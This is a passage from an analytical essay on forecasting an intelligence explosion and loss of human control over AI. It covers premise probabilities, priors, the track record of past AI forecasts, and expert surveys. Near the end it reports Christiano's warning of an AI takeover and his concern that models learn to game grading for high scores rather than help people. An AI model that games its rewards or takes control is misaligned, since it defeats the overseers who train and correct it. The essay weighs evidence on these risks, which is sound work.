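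It is easy to estimate each premise separately, forgetting to assume that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying separate estimates is correct only if the premises are independent, and these probably are not. For example, very fast growth would make a decisive advantage more likely and also leave people less time to respond. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true, or fairly safe, in which case each has a 65% chance. Each premise then has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is 44%, compared with 33% from simple multiplication. If the two figures are 90% and 10% instead, each premise has a 50% chance overall, and the chance that all five are true is 30%, compared with 3% from simple multiplication.

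The truth of one premise can also make another less likely. For example, a machine that visibly gained power might frighten governments into acting in time. If each of the five premises had a 20% chance of being false and no two were ever false together, one would always be false, and the conclusion would never be true. Five estimates of 80% are therefore compatible with any overall chance from 0% to 80%.

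People could also lose control in other ways, which raises the total probability. The last row below includes an assumed 10% chance that they lose control in some other way, such as gradual disempowerment, if the five-premise argument fails.

| | Each premise 80% | Each premise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent premises | 33% | 3% |
| Premises that tend to be true together | 44% | 30% |
| Independent premises plus another route | 39% | 13% |

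In the bottom right cell, about three-quarters of the risk comes from the other route. A critic who showed that the main argument was very weak would rule out only a small part of that risk.

The number of steps is partly a matter of presentation. If a critic splits each of the five premises in two and gives all ten parts an 80% chance, the total drops from 33% to 11%, although the argument has not changed. Each part should have been given about 89%, but few people raise their estimates when they divide a claim. A defender can inflate the total by merging several doubtful steps into one that sounds plausible. The multiplication is most useful for finding the premise on which two people disagree, and the final percentage deserves much less trust.

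### What makes a claim extraordinary

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on defenders of the hypothesis because he considers it an extraordinary claim, meaning one that deserves a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. He says people should give it low credence until its defenders do much more than show that hyperfast growth is physically possible, that the evidence does not rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. He thinks the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though he accepts that others may disagree.

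The principle follows from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is ten times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it is not would raise a prior probability of 0.1% to about 1%, 1% to about 9%, and 10% to about 53%. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore reach very different conclusions because their priors differ.

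A defender can reply that the prior probability of an explosion depends on which cases it is compared with. An explosion looks very unlikely compared with other cases of accelerating growth, such as von Foerster's population curve, because nearly all of them levelled off. It looks less strange compared with past changes in the pace of the world economy. By Hanson's estimates, the economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, so growth has already sped up roughly sixtyfold once.

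This second class gives defenders of the hypothesis less support than it seems to. It contains two changes in about ten thousand years, farming and industry, so the chance of another in any given decade is about 0.2%. But that figure is for a decade picked at random. It may not apply to a decade in which machines do a growing share of AI research, since no earlier decade is quite like that.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) compares building a self-improving machine to making self-replicating life from simple chemicals. Biologists have tried to make such life for seventy years. They have produced many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. Klainerman thinks a machine that keeps improving its own ability to improve is a far more ambitious goal. He also asks what training objective could have led a machine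 from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and says that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain how machines would produce new concepts of that kind at an accelerating pace.

His comparison is fair to predictions of self-improvement with no people involved, but less fair to an explosion that begins with people and machines working together. People already use machines to help improve machines, whereas biologists have no partly living cell to improve. An explosion might also make much of its progress through ordinary engineering before it needed an idea as deep as relativity.

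The evidence from 2026 changes the prior probability of the hypothesis only a little. A doubling of Anthropic's pace fits all of Toner and colleagues' scenarios, so it is only slightly more likely if an intelligence explosion is coming than if it is not. Thorstad is right that defenders have not met the burden of proof he sets for them. But his low prior rests on a disputed comparison class, so it is too weak to make it uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

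### The record of dated forecasts

The founders of AI research were badly overconfident. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

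*Chess and Informatics* records that in 1968 the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy and Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. He won the deciding match 4.5 to 1.5, but lost one game, the first that a computer had ever won against a master. Simon and Newell's prediction came true about thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

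Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Later forecasters mostly predicted later dates. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

| Forecast | Date given | Result by December 2026 |
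|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: computer chess champion | 1968 | happened in 1997 |
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1985 | missed |
| Minsky: problem of AI substantially solved | about the 1990s | missed |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | missed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | open |
| Kurzweil: human-level machine intelligence | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2045 | open |

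Good's miss is the most forgivable, because he claimed only a better than even chance, and forecasts made at 51% should fail almost half the time. Vinge's forecast and Kurzweil's first date no longer look foolish. Klainerman recounts that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Institute. However, no machine yet meets Good's standard of surpassing every human at every intellectual activity.

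Vinge's forecast may be impossible to score, because he allowed so many routes to superhuman intelligence. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened, since companies build aircraft that no single person fully understands. Klainerman quotes Sam Altman's claim from June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Without an agreed test, someone could declare the forecast fulfilled in 2026 and others could still dispute that in 2031.

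Unlike Simon, recent experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of those seven problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in less than a year. In another survey of the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's questions soon after the survey closed, though the questions change and later sets may be harder.

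The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people who took its survey were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for machines that are better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead is some reason to take that date seriously, but Simon's generation also understood its own programs well. Those programs improved on narrow tasks roughly as their makers hoped, but their makers wrongly supposed that the rest of intelligence would be about as easy.

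Apart from Kurzweil's singularity, all the dates in the table are for the arrival of capable machines. Even if those dates were all correct, that would not show whether people could control the machines.

### What experts expect

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on AI, asked researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of 299 researchers, 9% thought the argument quite likely to be correct and 20% thought it likely. Another 24% gave it about an even chance, 24% called it unlikely and 23% quite unlikely.

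More respondents doubted the argument (47%) than accepted it (29%). But the question was conditional and used the word "could", so a researcher could call the argument likely and still expect machines to need another century before they did nearly all research. The answers are also three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 wave "should be out soon".

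The same 2023 survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, which is close to a permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. Audience members at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% when asked a similar question beforehand, but they had chosen to attend an event on the subject and so were not a random sample.

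Wording can matter even more than the choice of people. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but even odds that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. These answers, sixty-nine years apart, seem inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an even larger effect. In an earlier survey by the institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as lightning strikes, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a survey's headline dates also depend on how analysts fit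 curves to the answers and combine them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more careful definition. Its panel made forecasts in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, assuming they do, gave 2050 as the median year. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

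Half of 80% is 40%, so on these figures the chance passes one half some years after 2050, although news reports tend to shorten the forecast to "experts expect it by 2050". The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress again. Its experts and superforecasters expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

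The panel's closest question to the singularity was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave an 11% chance to the highest level of the scale, an effect comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave it 8.5%. An effect that large would be a fundamental break in human history, but the forecasts don't cover who would be in charge afterwards.

Paul Christiano has made a much more urgent forecast. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Forbes Australia, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping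 people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

This is at least a forecast about control, and it has a date, late 2029, but Christiano puts no number on "high risk." If no takeover has happened by 2030, he can say that people were lucky, and he might be right. His warning also does not depend on the gradual takeoff he described in 2018, which would not have time to happen before the end of 2029 unless growth picks up almost at once.

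### Why many forecasts may count as few

A long list of worried experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because their opinions are not independent. Many of them learned the argument from Good, Vinge or Bostrom, and they now follow the same benchmarks. If Good's reasoning has a gap, everyone who relies on it makes the same error, and adding more forecasters who share that error does little to improve the average forecast.

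The people giving these warnings also hear one another. Klainerman describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies on 8 September 2026 of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. His posts received more than 170 million views within days. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) then reported one researcher's estimate, made after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, and by 10 September Semafor had reported that leading figures in the field had reaffirmed the warning. These people may all have held their views for years, but they spoke that week partly in response to one another, so a reader who treats each headline as new evidence will count some of the evidence several times.

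Preferences can also be mistaken for forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could reasonably want that, so the result is weak evidence of how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is.

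Sceptical forecasts have the same weakness. Experts who expect slow progress may all be relying on the memory of Simon and Minsky, in which case their agreement should count as only one piece of evidence. A forecast adds most when the forecaster knows something that others do not. METR's staff, for instance, saw data inside Anthropic that outsiders could not. Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of their panel's reasoning, so readers can check whether two experts who gave the same number had different reasons. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.
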